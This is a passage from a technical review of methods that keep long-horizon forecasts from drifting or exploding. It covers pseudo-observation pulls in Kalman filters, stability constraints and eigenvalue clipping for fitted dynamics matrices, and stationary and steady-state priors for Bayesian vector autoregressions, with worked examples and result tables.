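| Variable | Linear model: no pull | Linear model: pull | Nonlinear model: no pull | Nonlinear model: pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissolved oxygen | 29.7 | 16.7 | 25.1 | 14.4 |
| pH | 116.7 | 21.9 | 87.9 | 21.8 |
| Temperature | 31.1 | 16.2 | 64.5 | 16.2 |

Without the pull, the linear model's typical pH error was larger than the range of the data. With it, the forecast stayed accurate for about five days, then settled at the average while the measurements kept fluctuating. Pulling the wave height to its past average improved the oxygen forecast. Oxygen's daily swings had been shrinking before the forecast began, and the nonlinear model continued this decline, but the real swings stopped shrinking.

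These forecasts start near turning points, so they overstate the usual benefit. A second experiment avoids this problem by averaging ten forecasts per variable from randomly selected origins. Each forecast is 960 steps (ten days) long, and the experiment uses all 96 readings a day. It also adds a larger model, with 97 state components, that can follow the shape of the daily cycle more closely. The outside models used for comparison are a seasonal ARIMA model and Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook.

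| Method | Oxygen | pH | Temperature | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no pull | 33.5 | 60.1 | 107.9 | 67.2 |
| Small model, plain average | 14.4 | 35.0 | 38.1 | 29.2 |
| Small model, recent weighting | 16.0 | 27.6 | 34.3 | 26.0 |
| Larger model, no pull | 25.4 | 61.7 | 104.8 | 64.0 |
| Larger model, plain average | 10.8 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 27.3 |
| Larger model, recent weighting | 11.1 | 24.8 | 31.9 | 22.6 |
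| Seasonal ARIMA | 15.3 | 65.1 | 109.3 | 63.2 |
| Prophet | 16.1 | 25.6 | 71.1 | 37.6 |

The pull more than halved the average error of both models. The paper's headline reduction of over 60 percent holds only for the version with recent weighting; the plain average cut errors by 57 percent. The pull also mattered far more than model size. The small model with a pull had less than half the average error of the larger model without one, and ran in about 5 seconds or less, compared with 32 for the larger model.

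Ten ten-day forecasts cover 100 days, but there are only 88 days of readings, so forecasts from the same pond would have to overlap, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of forecasts. The researchers set R by hand to give reasonable uncertainty bounds and a settling time that matched the slow variation in the data. They suggest searching over powers of ten and mention repeated validation on random subsamples as an alternative. If a forecaster picks R after seeing the test period, the results will overstate the forecasts' accuracy.

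### Competitors that the experiment left out

All the competing methods extended a line. The seasonal ARIMA model differences the data twice, once from step to step and once from day to day, so its forecasts follow a line with a daily pattern on top. Dabrowski and colleagues configured Prophet with a linear trend. The experiment is therefore good evidence that, in these ponds, forecasts that return to an average beat forecasts that follow a line over ten days, but it doesn't show that pseudo-observations are better than simpler ways to avoid extending a line.

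The simplest baseline would be the past average of the level plus the usual daily cycle. The pseudo-observation method gives this same forecast when R is zero. Even with a positive R, most of a ten-day forecast may lie close to the average. If the half-life were one day, the gap between the forecast and the average would, over the ten days, average only 14 percent of its starting size. The errors would then depend mainly on how well the average predicted the level, and the filter's gradual approach to the average would matter mostly in the first two or three days.

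The version with recent weighting raises a similar doubt, because a damped trend with a daily cycle might have done as well. Dabrowski and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so a state loses half its weight in 6.6 steps, or about an hour and 40 minutes with a reading every 15 minutes. The "average" is therefore close to the level at the forecast origin, and the pull mostly keeps the forecast near that level. A damped trend would also hold the level roughly where it was. Recent weighting worked better than the plain average of the whole past for pH and temperature, but for oxygen the plain average had the lower error, by 0.3 percentage points in the larger model and 1.6 in the small one.

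### Intervals built on invented data

The pull also narrows the prediction intervals. In the local linear trend example, the standard deviation at the fortieth step falls from about 29 to 7. Some narrowing is right if the series does return to its average, because old shocks then fade. But the filter treats each pseudo-observation as a new, independent reading, when they all repeat one number that the filter computed from data it had already used.

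Other fields also use pseudo-observations, mostly to impose facts about the system. *Invariant Kalman Filtering with Noise-Free Pseudo-Measurements* (2024) deals with constraints that hold exactly, so the variance should drop to zero in the directions they determine. *Preserving Nonlinear Constraints in Variational Flow Filtering Data Assimilation* (2024) allows for approximate constraints by giving each pseudo-observation a covariance that reflects how much violation the user will accept. R has much the same role in the pond method, where it reflects how far the level may stray from the average. However, the forecaster has no physical law to determine where that average should be.

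The filter's variance does not include the uncertainty about the average. In the random-walk example, the standard deviation settles at 3. If the past average has a standard error of 5 as an estimate of where the series will settle, the standard deviation should be about 5.8, nearly twice as large. Dabrowski and colleagues compared only the errors of the point forecasts and did not check how often the measurements fell inside the narrower intervals.

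R also affects both the speed of the return and the width of the intervals, so a forecaster who raises it to slow the return gets wider intervals, whether or not the data justify them. The researchers propose estimating R from the data in future work, using expectation maximisation. This would need care because the pseudo-observations don't exist in the historical data, so the estimate would have to come from how well earlier forecasts matched what followed.

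### Where the long-run value comes from

Dabrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed average is a limitation and suggest letting it change over time. Even if the long-run value is constant, a past average may be a poor estimate of it. *A Randomized Missing Data Approach to Robust Filtering and Forecasting* (2021), which forecasts inflation with several state-space models, points out that estimating the long-run mean precisely requires a large sample if the series is close to a random walk.

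In that study, the model forecast poorly at longer horizons when it had to estimate the mean. A version with the mean fixed at 2 percent, the central bank's inflation target, did far better than a model with no mean reversion. This suggests looking for a long-run value outside the data before averaging the past. For pond temperature, which has no official target, a farmer may have records from earlier seasons or know the usual range for the time of year. The filter works the same way with a pseudo-observation from any of these sources.

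Pseudo-observations can also continue a recent trend instead of lying near an average. *Proactive and Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding via PMUs and Particle Filters* (2023) gives a filter artificial data points to forecast a power grid's frequency a few seconds ahead. It creates them by extrapolating from the latest reading, using the first and second derivatives averaged over the last ten time steps. Extending the recent trend this way is reasonable over a few seconds but would worsen the drift in a ten-day forecast.

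### Earlier and later versions of the idea

Dabrowski and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no other study had introduced any form of mean reversion into state-space models to constrain forecasts. That claim is too broad, because Scott had already published a trend model whose slope returns to a long-run rate, and a stationary AR(1) is itself a simple state-space model that reverts to a mean.

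Researchers who track ships had also used the idea for long-horizon forecasts. Their standard model treats a ship's velocity as a random walk, which makes its position a local linear trend. *Modeling vessel kinematics using a stochastic mean-reverting process for long-term prediction* (2016) replaces the random walk with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time counterpart of an AR(1), so the velocity returns to a typical value. Millefiori, Braca and Horn (2019) explain in *Pattern of life model parameterization for exploitation in Command and Control systems* that the variance of the predicted position then grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its cube. In *Performance Assessment of Vessel Dynamic Models for Long-Term Prediction Using Heterogeneous Data*, Millefiori and Braca (2017) compared the two models on radar data and ships' own position broadcasts and found considerable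 advantages for the mean-reverting model.

In the ship model, only the velocity reverts, because a cargo ship doesn't return to its average position. The model originally assumed that a ship never changes course. Millefiori and colleagues later added a way to detect when a ship has passed a waypoint and started a new leg with a different typical velocity. A pond forecaster could use a similar test to detect when the old average no longer applies.

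Correcting a filter with assumed future values also has precedents. Banbura, Giannone and Lenza (2015), in *Conditional forecasts and scenario analysis with vector autoregressions for large cross-sections*, use Kalman filtering to forecast some economic variables given an assumed path for others. The combination of features in the pond method seems to be new. The method takes the assumed value from the model's own past states, gives it to the filter at every step, and uses B* to limit the pull to chosen components.

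A forecaster can get the same pull without inventing data by writing it into the prediction step. For a level with long-run value μ, the prediction becomes

$$\hat\ell_h = \varphi\,\hat\ell_{h-1} + (1-\varphi)\,\mu$$

Clark does this for the slopes in his mortality model. *State Space Modeling of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process with Measurement Error* (2026) adds a pull on the level to a model for microbiome data. Its pull coefficient is φ = e^(−θΔ), where θ is the rate of reversion and Δ is the time between samples, so the model can handle uneven sampling. In both cases, the forecaster can estimate φ from the history along with the other coefficients, though the estimate tends to be too low in short samples.

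The built-in version gives a constant φ from the first step and, for a single level, cannot overshoot. The pseudo-observation method has a practical advantage when a forecaster already has a fitted model that works well at short horizons, because it leaves that model unchanged until the forecast begins. It also runs in any software that accepts a Kalman filter with a changing observation matrix. Switching to a reverting transition matrix at the forecast origin would be just as easy and would make the speed of the pull explicit.

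The closest later use comes from banking, in Rostampour's (2025) *Stabilising Lifetime PD Models under Forecast Uncertainty*, which does not cite the pond study. Accounting rules require banks to estimate the probability that borrowers will default over the life of a loan, and that probability depends on the economy for years ahead. Rostampour gives a Kalman filter two observations each quarter: the economists' forecast and a neutral long-run state of the economy, which he calls an anchor. The anchor has a variance of 0.25 for the first 20 quarters and zero after that, so from then on the filter returns the neutral state.

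Rostampour tested the anchor on a simulated portfolio of 10,000 borrowers. The anchored filter's error in estimating the state of the economy was 38 percent lower than an ordinary filter's, and the variance of the default forecasts fell from 0.00118 to 0.00021. The lower variance is weak evidence of accuracy, because pulling every forecast toward one fixed value reduces variance even if the value is wrong. Rostampour also reports that the ordinary filter sometimes followed the economy more closely in a scenario with a sudden crash and rebound, like the one in the pandemic.

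The anchor could do more harm in a long recession. Rostampour's economic index is already an AR(1) with φ = 0.9, so it would return to neutral without the anchor. With his settings, if the economists' forecast stays 2 units below neutral for several years, the ordinary filter's estimate settles 1.85 units below neutral and the anchored filter's only 0.95. If the economists are right, the bank will underestimate the downturn by about half for as long as it lasts.

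## Restricting estimated dynamics so that forecasts settle

Forecasters who pull a level toward an average must choose the average and the speed of the return. Those who estimate the whole transition matrix of a many-series model from data can instead require only that its spectral radius be at most 1. Engineers call such a matrix stable, and its forecasts cannot grow exponentially. Some methods require a spectral radius strictly below 1 and others allow exactly 1, which makes a large difference at long horizons.

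### Why a fitted matrix can be unstable

Least squares chooses the matrix that best predicts each state from the previous one, without limiting the matrix's eigenvalues. Suppose a stable series starts with the values 2, 3 and 5, measured as deviations from a known mean. The least-squares coefficient is (2 × 3 + 3 × 5)/(2² + 3²) ≈ 1.6, so the fitted model forecasts exponential growth. A longer sample would include the return to the mean and usually bring the estimate below 1.

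With one series and a reasonable sample, an estimate of φ above 1 is uncommon because estimates tend to be too low. This bias no longer keeps the estimated eigenvalues below 1 in absolute value when the number of series approaches the number of time steps. For example, if 20 series are observed 21 times, a 20 × 20 matrix can fit all 20 steps exactly. The inverse of that matrix fits the same data exactly in reverse order, and its eigenvalues are the reciprocals of the original ones, so 0.8 becomes 1.25. If the series behave the same way forwards and backwards in time, as unrelated AR(1) series with normal shocks do, an eigenvalue is as likely to be above 1 as below it. The forecast can explode if even one of the twenty is above 1.

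Siddiqi, Boots and Gordon, in *A Constraint Generation Approach to Learning Stable Linear Dynamical Systems*, report that least-squares models fitted to scarce data are unstable in almost any domain. In one example, they fitted a model with a seven-component state to 14 overlapping weeks of pharmacy sales in 22 drug categories, and its simulated sales diverged.

Adding lags has much the same effect as adding series. Stacking the recent values of all the series into one long state turns a model with several lags into a one-step model. The matrix that moves this state forward is called the companion matrix. With 20 series and 4 lags, it has 1,600 coefficients to estimate and 80 eigenvalues, any of which could be too large.

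### Constraints and stable parameterisations

The obvious remedy is to minimise the same errors over stable matrices only. But this is a hard problem because a mixture of two stable matrices can be unstable. Siddiqi and colleagues give this example:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 10 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have 0.3 as their only eigenvalue, but their average has an eigenvalue of 5.3. The set of stable matrices is therefore not convex, and an optimiser can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

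An earlier method by Lacy and Bernstein instead restricts the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector in one step. This value is never smaller than the spectral radius, and the matrices for which it is at most 1 do form a convex set, but that set excludes many stable matrices, including the two above.

Constraint generation, a method from Siddiqi and colleagues, is less strict. It starts from the least-squares solution, finds the direction in which the matrix lengthens vectors most, and adds a linear constraint that rules that solution out. It solves the problem again and repeats until no eigenvalue exceeds 1, which usually happens while the largest singular value is still above 1. Finally, it moves back toward the previous, unstable solution as far as it can while remaining stable.

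On a video of rising steam, modeled with a ten-component state, constraint generation raised the squared one-step error by 45 percent compared with least squares, and Lacy and Bernstein's method raised it by 103 percent. On the drug sales, Lacy and Bernstein's method gave a stable model, but its simulated sales quickly moved away from the right magnitude. A constraint that damps the dynamics too much can therefore cause the forecast drift it was meant to prevent.

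Mamakoukas, Xherija and Murphey (2020), in *Memory-Efficient Learning of Stable Linear Dynamical Systems for Prediction and Control*, write the matrix in a form that can't be unstable:

$$A = S^{-1}OCS$$

In the factorization $A = S^{-1}OCS$, S is any invertible matrix and changes the coordinates. In the new coordinates, C shrinks vectors or leaves their length alone, and O rotates or reflects them. Since $A^h = S^{-1}(OC)^hS$ and OC never lengthens a vector, the powers of A stay bounded. The algorithm adjusts S, O and C in small steps to reduce the prediction error, so every intermediate A is stable and the user can stop at any time. With a 150-component state, it used about 5 megabytes of memory, compared with 3.78 gigabytes for constraint generation.

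With 40 components, the error of Mamakoukas and colleagues' method on the steam video was 5.6 percent above that of least squares, compared with 24.9 percent for constraint generation. These errors are computed on the training data, where no stable matrix can fit better than least squares, so they measure how much the stability constraint worsens the fit, not how well the model forecasts.

In a more practical test, a simulated robot arm's controller used the fitted model to trace a figure of eight from 50 starting positions. The average error was 7,556 with least squares and about 0.08 with either Mamakoukas and colleagues' method or constraint generation. A weighted least-squares method also produced a stable matrix, but its error was 38.7, so stability alone did not make a model useful.

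In the three videos that Mamakoukas and colleagues examined most closely, every stable solution had a spectral radius of 1 to the precision reported. We should expect this when the least-squares solution is unstable, because the best-fitting stable matrix then lies on the boundary of the constraint. Forecasts from such a matrix no longer explode, but some part of them may never fade.

### Clipping the eigenvalues after the fit

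A simpler method is to fit the matrix by least squares and then repair it. Guo, Han and Ravichandar (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Spectral Clipping*, split the fitted matrix into its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and replace each eigenvalue λ whose absolute value is 1 or more with

$$\frac{\lambda}{|\lambda|}\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

where ε is zero or a small positive number. They then reassemble the matrix with its original eigenvectors. For a complex pair of eigenvalues, this keeps the length of the cycle and removes its growth.

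Suppose the series in the running example, now 10 above its mean of 90, interacts with a second series that is at its mean. Least squares gives this matrix for the two gaps:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.93 & 0.10 \\ 0.10 & 0.93 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1.03, for the two series moving together, and 0.83, for the difference between them. The starting gaps of 10 and 0 divide equally between these two patterns, so the forecast for the first series is

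$$\hat y_{T+h|T} = 90 + 5 \times 1.03^h + 5 \times 0.83^h$$

Clipping the eigenvalue 1.03 to 1 gives a reassembled matrix with 0.915 on the diagonal and 0.085 off it. Clipping it to 0.99, using ε = 0.01, gives 0.91 on the diagonal and 0.08 off it.

| Horizon | Unclipped (1.03) | Clipped to 1 | Clipped to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.30 | 99.15 | 99.10 |
| 10 | 97.5 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| 50 | 111.9 | 95.0 | 93.0 |
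| 200 | 1,937 | 95.0 | 90.7 |

All three forecasts fall at first as the difference between the series fades. Clipping to 1 removes the growth, but the forecast has settled at 95 by h = 50 instead of returning to the mean, because the clipped matrix has a unit root. If the true eigenvalue were 0.95, the right forecast at h = 50 would be 90.4. Clipping to 1 would then cut the error from 21.5 to 4.6, and clipping to 0.99 would cut it to 2.6.

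Guo and colleagues tested clipping on 285 videos of moving textures, such as running water, by extending each video far beyond its original length. The table shows image-quality scores. Lower scores are better, and the original videos average 18.9. Some failed forecasts received a score of 10,000.

| Method | Score after 500 frames | Score after 3,000 frames | Videos still moving |
|---|---|---|---|
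| Least squares | 905 | 6,356 | 62% |
| Mamakoukas and colleagues' method | 833 | 4,243 | 22% |
| Clipping to 1 | 18.9 | 1,075 | 54% |
| Clipping to 0.99 | 706 | 10,000 | 0% |

(The last column counts any sufficiently large change between the final frames, so an exploding forecast can also count as moving, which may explain the high figure for least squares.)

Clipping to 1 worked far better than clipping to 0.99 because running water doesn't settle. With an eigenvalue of 0.99, less than 1 percent of a pattern remains after 500 frames, and the picture fades to black. For a robot arm with only 100 measurements, clipping to 0.99 worked better. The average position error was 1.9 centimetres, compared with 6.9 after clipping to 1 and 7.5 with least squares. Guo and colleagues suggest that the arm's true spectral radius was close to 0.99. With 3,000 measurements, all three methods had average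 errors between 1.6 and 1.8 centimetres.

So ε is effectively an assumption about the system's long-run behaviour, and the forecaster needs a reason for the value chosen. Clipping also does not correct errors in the eigenvectors. With the 100 robot measurements, constraint generation had an error of 1.7 centimetres, about a quarter of the error after clipping to 1.

The main advantage of clipping is speed. For a simulated robot hand turning a pen, fitting and clipping took 0.4 seconds, while Mamakoukas and colleagues' method took about two hours. However, Guo and colleagues tested only deterministic systems. In a model with random shocks, clipping to 1 would let some shocks accumulate as in a random walk.

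### Priors that exclude unstable matrices

A Bayesian forecast averages over the posterior, the distribution of the matrix's coefficients after the data have updated the prior, instead of relying on one estimated matrix. Even a small share of unstable matrices can dominate that average. Suppose 90 percent of the posterior has an eigenvalue of 0.95 and 10 percent has 1.05. If the gap starts at 10, the average forecast fifty steps ahead is 12.2, although 90 percent of the posterior implies a gap below 1.

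Heaps (2020), in *Enforcing stationarity through the prior in vector autoregressions*, shows how quickly this problem grows with the number of variables. A vector autoregression predicts each of several series from past values of all of them. Heaps fitted versions with four lags to 156 quarters of US economic data, differenced where necessary, and held back the next 40. The table compares Heaps's prior, which allows only stationary models, with two commonly used priors. One is the Minnesota prior, which shrinks the model toward a separate simple autoregression for each series, and the other is an ordinary normal prior on the coefficients. The scores are for joint forecasts of output, consumer prices and an interest rate, and lower is better.

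| Variables | Posterior share stationary: Minnesota | Posterior share stationary: normal | Score: stationary prior | Score: Minnesota | Score: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 0.837 | 0.905 | 1.007 |
| 10 | 36% | 85% | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.814 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.801 | 0.901 | 0.872 |

With 20 variables and the normal prior, a forecaster who drew matrices from the ordinary posterior and discarded the unstable ones would keep only about 3 draws in 10,000. Placing a prior directly on the stationary region is also difficult because the region's shape becomes very complicated as lags and series are added. For one series, the region is an interval with one lag and a triangle with two.

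Heaps avoids this by describing the model with different parameters. In a single series, a partial autocorrelation is the correlation between two values after accounting for those in between, and any set of partial autocorrelations between −1 and 1 gives a stationary model. Heaps uses the matrix version of this result, then transforms the matrices so that their entries can take any value. Modellers can then use standard priors and sampling software.

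The stationary prior had the best joint score at every size. With three variables, its score was 8 and 17 percent lower than those of the other two priors, even though their posteriors were already stationary, so the choice of prior must have affected the forecasts in some way besides excluding unstable matrices. For consumer prices with 20 variables, however, the stationary prior did worse than the others on a score that heavily penalises outcomes to which the forecast gave low probability (1.61, compared with 1.38 and 1.42).

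### Rescaling the whole matrix

Heaps, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian inference of sparsity in stable vector autoregressive processes*, wanted a stationary prior that also lets many coefficients be exactly zero. Heaps's earlier transformation scrambles the zeros, so they use a rescaling instead:

$$\varphi_s = \frac{u^s Z_s}{\rho^s}$$

Here $\varphi_s$ is the matrix of coefficients on the values s steps back. With one series and one lag, it is the pull coefficient φ. The matrices $Z_s$ are unrestricted, ρ is the spectral radius of the companion matrix built from them, and u is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying the coefficients at each lag s by $c^s$ multiplies every eigenvalue of the companion matrix by c. Dividing by $\rho^s$ therefore brings the spectral radius to 1, and multiplying by $u^s$ then brings it to u. Any entry that is zero in $Z_s$ is also zero in $\varphi_s$.

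If Z is the two-series matrix above and u = 0.95, rescaling changes the eigenvalues from 1.03 and 0.83 to 0.95 and 0.77, and the forecast at h = 50 becomes 90.4. Rescaling shrinks every eigenvalue by the same proportion, whereas clipping would have left 0.83 unchanged. The model estimates u and the Z matrices together instead of rescaling after the fit, so the second eigenvalue can be larger if that fits the data better. The prior gives each coefficient linking one series to another some probability of being exactly zero.

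Heaps and colleagues simulated 540 stationary datasets with 5, 10 or 20 series, 200 or 1,000 time steps, and one, two or four lags. They analysed each with this prior and with a similar sparse prior that allowed instability. Without the constraint, 10 percent of the analyses placed some posterior probability on unstable matrices, up to 16 percent. This happened mostly when few of the true coefficients were zero, and the constraint also improved the identification of zeros most in those cases. When half or more of the coefficients were zero, results were generally similar with and without the constraint. The simulations used the prior's rescaling formula, which favours the constrained model, and they did not test forecasts.

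The forecasting test used the 20-variable US dataset again, with horizons of one, two, four and eight quarters. Heaps and colleagues compared five priors:

| Prior | Allows exact zeros | Requires stationarity | Posterior samples that were stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | No | No | None |
| Normal | No | No | None |
| Heaps's earlier prior | No | Yes | All |
| Sparse | Yes | No | All |
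| Sparse and stationary | Yes | Yes | All |

The Minnesota and normal priors gave the worst forecasts, especially at longer horizons. Requiring stationarity improved the forecasts, but allowing zeros improved them more. The prior with both features had the best scores for most variables and horizons, most noticeably for the Federal Reserve's interest rate.

However, every sample from the sparse prior was already stationary, so a stationarity requirement would have removed none of them. The further gain from the combined prior must come from how it weights the stable matrices. In this dataset, a forecaster could have avoided explosive forecasts just by setting enough coefficients to zero.

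The neuroscience application concerns connections between brain regions and doesn't compare forecasts. It uses recordings from four people with epilepsy, covering 8 to 13 brain regions and 231 to 685 time steps of 30 seconds. Only one person had sensors in both hemispheres. In one of the two frequency bands, that person's left-to-right links had markedly higher posterior probabilities than the other links. The person's seizures started on the left and stopped after surgery there. This suggests that the model can find meaningful structure, but the evidence comes from one person.

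### What a stable matrix still allows

Stability keeps a forecast bounded, but the forecast can still settle at the wrong level. For example, an AR(1) with constant c = 0.9 and φ = 0.99 has a long-run mean c/(1 − φ) of 90. If the estimate of φ is 0.992 instead, the mean becomes 112.5. Both models are stable, but from a starting value of 100, the first model's forecast falls to 99.9 after one step and 96.1 after fifty, while the second's rises to 100.1 and 104.1. Choosing between them requires information about where the series should settle, which a prior can also supply.

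A forecaster may also impose stationarity on the wrong quantity. Binks, Heaps and colleagues (2023) note in *Bayesian inference on the order of stationary vector autoregressions* that stationarity is often implausible for raw series with trends or seasonal patterns, and more suitable for differenced data or for a component that reverts to a mean. If a forecaster fits a stationary model to output growth, for example, the forecast for the level of output still follows a line, and any error in the average growth rate accumulates.

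Even when the constraint applies to the level itself, it may have little effect over the horizon that matters. An eigenvalue of 0.999 has a half-life of 693 steps and leaves 95 percent of a gap after fifty. The effect is more striking in a trend model. Replacing both eigenvalues of 1 in the local linear trend with 0.999, and measuring the level from its mean of 90, gives

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.999 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.999 \end{pmatrix}$$

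This matrix is stable, but it lowers the running example's forecast at the fortieth step only from 180 to 176.5. The forecast keeps rising to about 830 after roughly a thousand steps, then turns back toward 90.

Estimation errors can grow temporarily in the same way. In Siddiqi and colleagues' matrix with 10 in the lower left corner, an error of 1 in the first component becomes an error of 10 in the second after one step. That error is 2.7 after three steps and 0.4 after five. Capping the largest singular value at 1 would prevent this growth, but it would also rule out the true model if the series do interact this strongly.

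Finally, requiring a spectral radius strictly below 1 is a mistake if the series has a unit root. Suppose a random walk with a shock variance of 1 is 10 above its past average, and the forecaster uses an AR(1) that returns to that average with φ = 0.99. After fifty steps, the forecast has moved 39 percent of the way back to the average, although the series has no tendency to return there. The typical error at that horizon is 8.1, compared with 7.1 for a forecast that stays at the current value. With φ = 0.9, which pulls the forecast back much faster, the error would be 12.2.

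## Priors on the long-run behaviour of several series

Over long horizons, output per person drifts upward and doesn't return to its past average, while the share of output spent on investment tends to return to its usual range. A model that makes both series revert, or lets both wander, will be wrong about one of them. Economists often forecast such series jointly, using a vector autoregression (VAR) with priors that specify which quantities should revert and how strongly.

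### A predictable path from the first observations

Without such priors, VARs have a fault that the economist Christopher Sims described in 1996 and 2000. In a model fitted by least squares, slow random movements in the past data tend to look as if they had been predictable from the first observations. Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Priors for the Long Run*, explain the fault with an AR(1). Substituting the equation into itself until only the first value is left gives

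$$y_t = \underbrace{\mu + \varphi^{\,t-1}(y_1 - \mu)}_{\text{deterministic component}} + \sum_{j=0}^{t-2}\varphi^j\varepsilon_{t-j}, \qquad \mu = \frac{c}{1-\varphi}$$

The deterministic component is the path the series would have followed from its first value without shocks, according to the fitted model. If φ = 1, this path is the straight line $y_1 + (t-1)c$. If φ is below 1, it is a curve that starts at the first value and bends toward the mean, and this curve can end up fitting movements that were really random when the model is estimated by least squares.

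Suppose a random walk with no drift and a shock standard deviation of 3 starts at 60 and happens to reach 100 after 50 steps, climbing faster at first. Least squares might then give φ = 0.97 and a mean of 111. The fitted model's deterministic component rises to 87 after 25 steps and 100 after 50, so the whole climb looks predictable. The forecast continues along this curve and reaches 107.7 after another 40 steps, although the best forecast is still 100.

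Least squares doesn't penalise such a distant mean, because it treats the first observation as given and measures only how well each later value follows from the one before. If the AR(1) in this example were true and had been running for a long time, its values would have a mean of 111 and a standard deviation of 12.3. A first value of 60 would be 4.1 standard deviations below the mean, where the probability density is about one five-thousandth of its value at the mean. Including this density in the fit would greatly lower the likelihood of these coefficients. But Giannone and colleagues doubt that this is the right solution, because most economic series are close to having a unit root and it isn't obvious what distribution their first values should have.

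A flat prior on c and φ makes the problem worse. Because c = μ(1 − φ), the same prior expressed in terms of μ and φ has a density proportional to |1 − φ|. This density falls to zero at the unit root, where the deterministic component is a straight line.

More data won't solve the problem if the series is a random walk. The deterministic component should then explain none of the variation, but Giannone and colleagues show that it explains more than half of it in about two-thirds of very large samples. They also show that if the forecast horizon is a fixed fraction of the sample, the gap between the fitted model's forecast and the best forecast grows with the square root of the sample size.

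### Seven US series

The deterministic component of a VAR with n series and p lags is made up of a constant and np exponential terms, so it can follow a much more complex path than an AR(1)'s. Giannone and colleagues fitted a VAR with five lags to quarterly US data from 1955 to 1994. Their seven series were output, consumption, investment, labour income, hours worked, inflation and a short-term interest rate, so the deterministic component had 35 exponential terms.

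The US interest rate rose until the early 1980s and then fell. According to the fitted model, most of this rise and fall was predictable in 1955, and so were the extremely low rates of around 2010. Rates did fall almost to zero by then, but nobody could have predicted that from five quarters of data in the 1950s. The problem was also marked for hours, inflation and the ratio of investment to output, which are persistent but have little or no trend.

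The usual Minnesota prior, centred on a random walk with a drift term for each series, hardly changed these paths. With the paper's own prior, the path for investment was close to a straight line, and the humps in inflation and the interest rate were no longer predictable. The choice of prior made little difference for output, which mostly follows a steady trend anyway.

Amisano (2016), in *Discussion of the paper*, calls the interest-rate example catchy but warns that estimated trends of this kind are likely to be erratic and noisy, so differences between the plotted paths may mean little. The forecast tests are therefore stronger evidence than the paths.

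### Stating a belief about the mean

One remedy is to give the model information about where the series should settle. This is awkward in the usual form of a VAR, because the long-run mean depends on the constant and all the lag coefficients together. Villani (2009), in *Steady-state priors for vector autoregressions*, rewrites the model around its mean. With one lag, this gives

$$y_t - \mu = B\,(y_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

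where μ is now a list of means, one for each series, and B is the matrix of coefficients. The forecaster can put a prior directly on μ, the steady state. Since the forecasts of a stationary VAR converge to μ, this prior has most effect at long horizons. The stationary prior of Heaps and colleagues, by comparison, restricts only the dynamics. They standardised their series and fitted a model with a mean of zero, which fixes each long-run mean at the sample average.

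*Homoscedastic steady-state BVAR (Villani, 2009)*, a worked example for the SteadyStateBVAR statistics package, reproduces Villani's model of the Swedish economy with quarterly data from 1980 to 2005. Sweden adopted an inflation target after a financial crisis in the early 1990s, so the model has one set of means up to 1992 and another afterwards. The table shows some of the prior ranges and the resulting estimates, in percent a year.

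| Long-run mean | 95% prior range | Middle of range | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish output growth, from 1993 | 2.0 to 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.3 |
| Swedish inflation, from 1993 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Swedish interest rate, from 1993 | 4.0 to 4.5 | 4.25 | 4.3 |
| Foreign output growth, from 1993 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Extra Swedish inflation before 1993 | 4.3 to 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 |

The estimates barely differ from the middle of the prior ranges. This is partly by design, because the ranges are narrow, but a persistent series also contains little information about its own mean. With a known φ, the standard error of the estimated mean of an AR(1) is

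$$\frac{\sigma}{(1-\varphi)\sqrt{T-1}}$$

With 100 past steps and a shock standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimated long-run mean is 1 for φ = 0.9 and 10 for φ = 0.99. If the prior range is plus or minus 1, its standard deviation is about 0.5, and the prior gets 80 percent of the weight when φ = 0.9 and 99.8 percent when φ = 0.99. Gustafsson and Villani (2025), in *Variational inference for steady-state BVARs*, acknowledge that the prior dominates when the dynamics are close to a unit root. They say this hasn't worried practitioners, who use the model because they have fairly strong beliefs about the mean.

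Gustafsson and Villani report that many central banks routinely use the steady-state prior, and that many studies have found substantial gains in accuracy. But *Can forecasting performance be improved by considering the steady state?* tested the prior on Swedish data from 1980 to 2004 and found that it significantly improved interest-rate forecasts but left inflation forecasts practically unchanged. A likely reason is that inflation is less persistent. In the worked example, its coefficient on its own previous value is 0.08, while the interest rate's is 0.76. Because inflation returns to its mean almost immediately, the data already contain plenty of evidence about where that mean is.

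Villani's method is also slow for large models because it estimates them by repeated random sampling. Gustafsson and Villani replace the sampling with a faster approximation. In a simulated system with two series and a largest eigenvalue of 0.79, the approximation's point forecasts up to 30 steps ahead were virtually identical to the original method's. However, it understated the uncertainty about the mean when the prior was weak.

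The steady-state prior assumes that a series has a mean to return to. In the random-walk example, a prior centred on the sample average of about 85 would pull the forecast down from 100, even though a random walk has no tendency to return to its average. The prior can also keep forecasts near an old mean after the true mean has shifted. *Steady-state modeling and macroeconomic forecasting quality* (Louzis, 2018) proposes a version with a steady state that can change over time.

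### Anchoring to long-run surveys

Forecasters who have no firm belief of their own can take the long-run value from a survey of professional forecasters. Suppose the survey puts inflation at 2 percent in the long run, and the forecaster gives this figure a standard deviation of 0.25. The data alone suggest a mean of 3.5 with a standard error of 1. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

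$$\mu = \frac{2/0.25^2 + 3.5/1^2}{1/0.25^2 + 1/1^2} = 2.09$$

If inflation is now 5 percent and φ = 0.9, the survey lowers the forecast for the next quarter only from 4.85 to 4.71 percent, but the forecast for five years ahead from 3.68 to 2.44 percent. The anchor therefore has little effect on short-run accuracy, and a good short-run record is weak evidence that the anchor is right.

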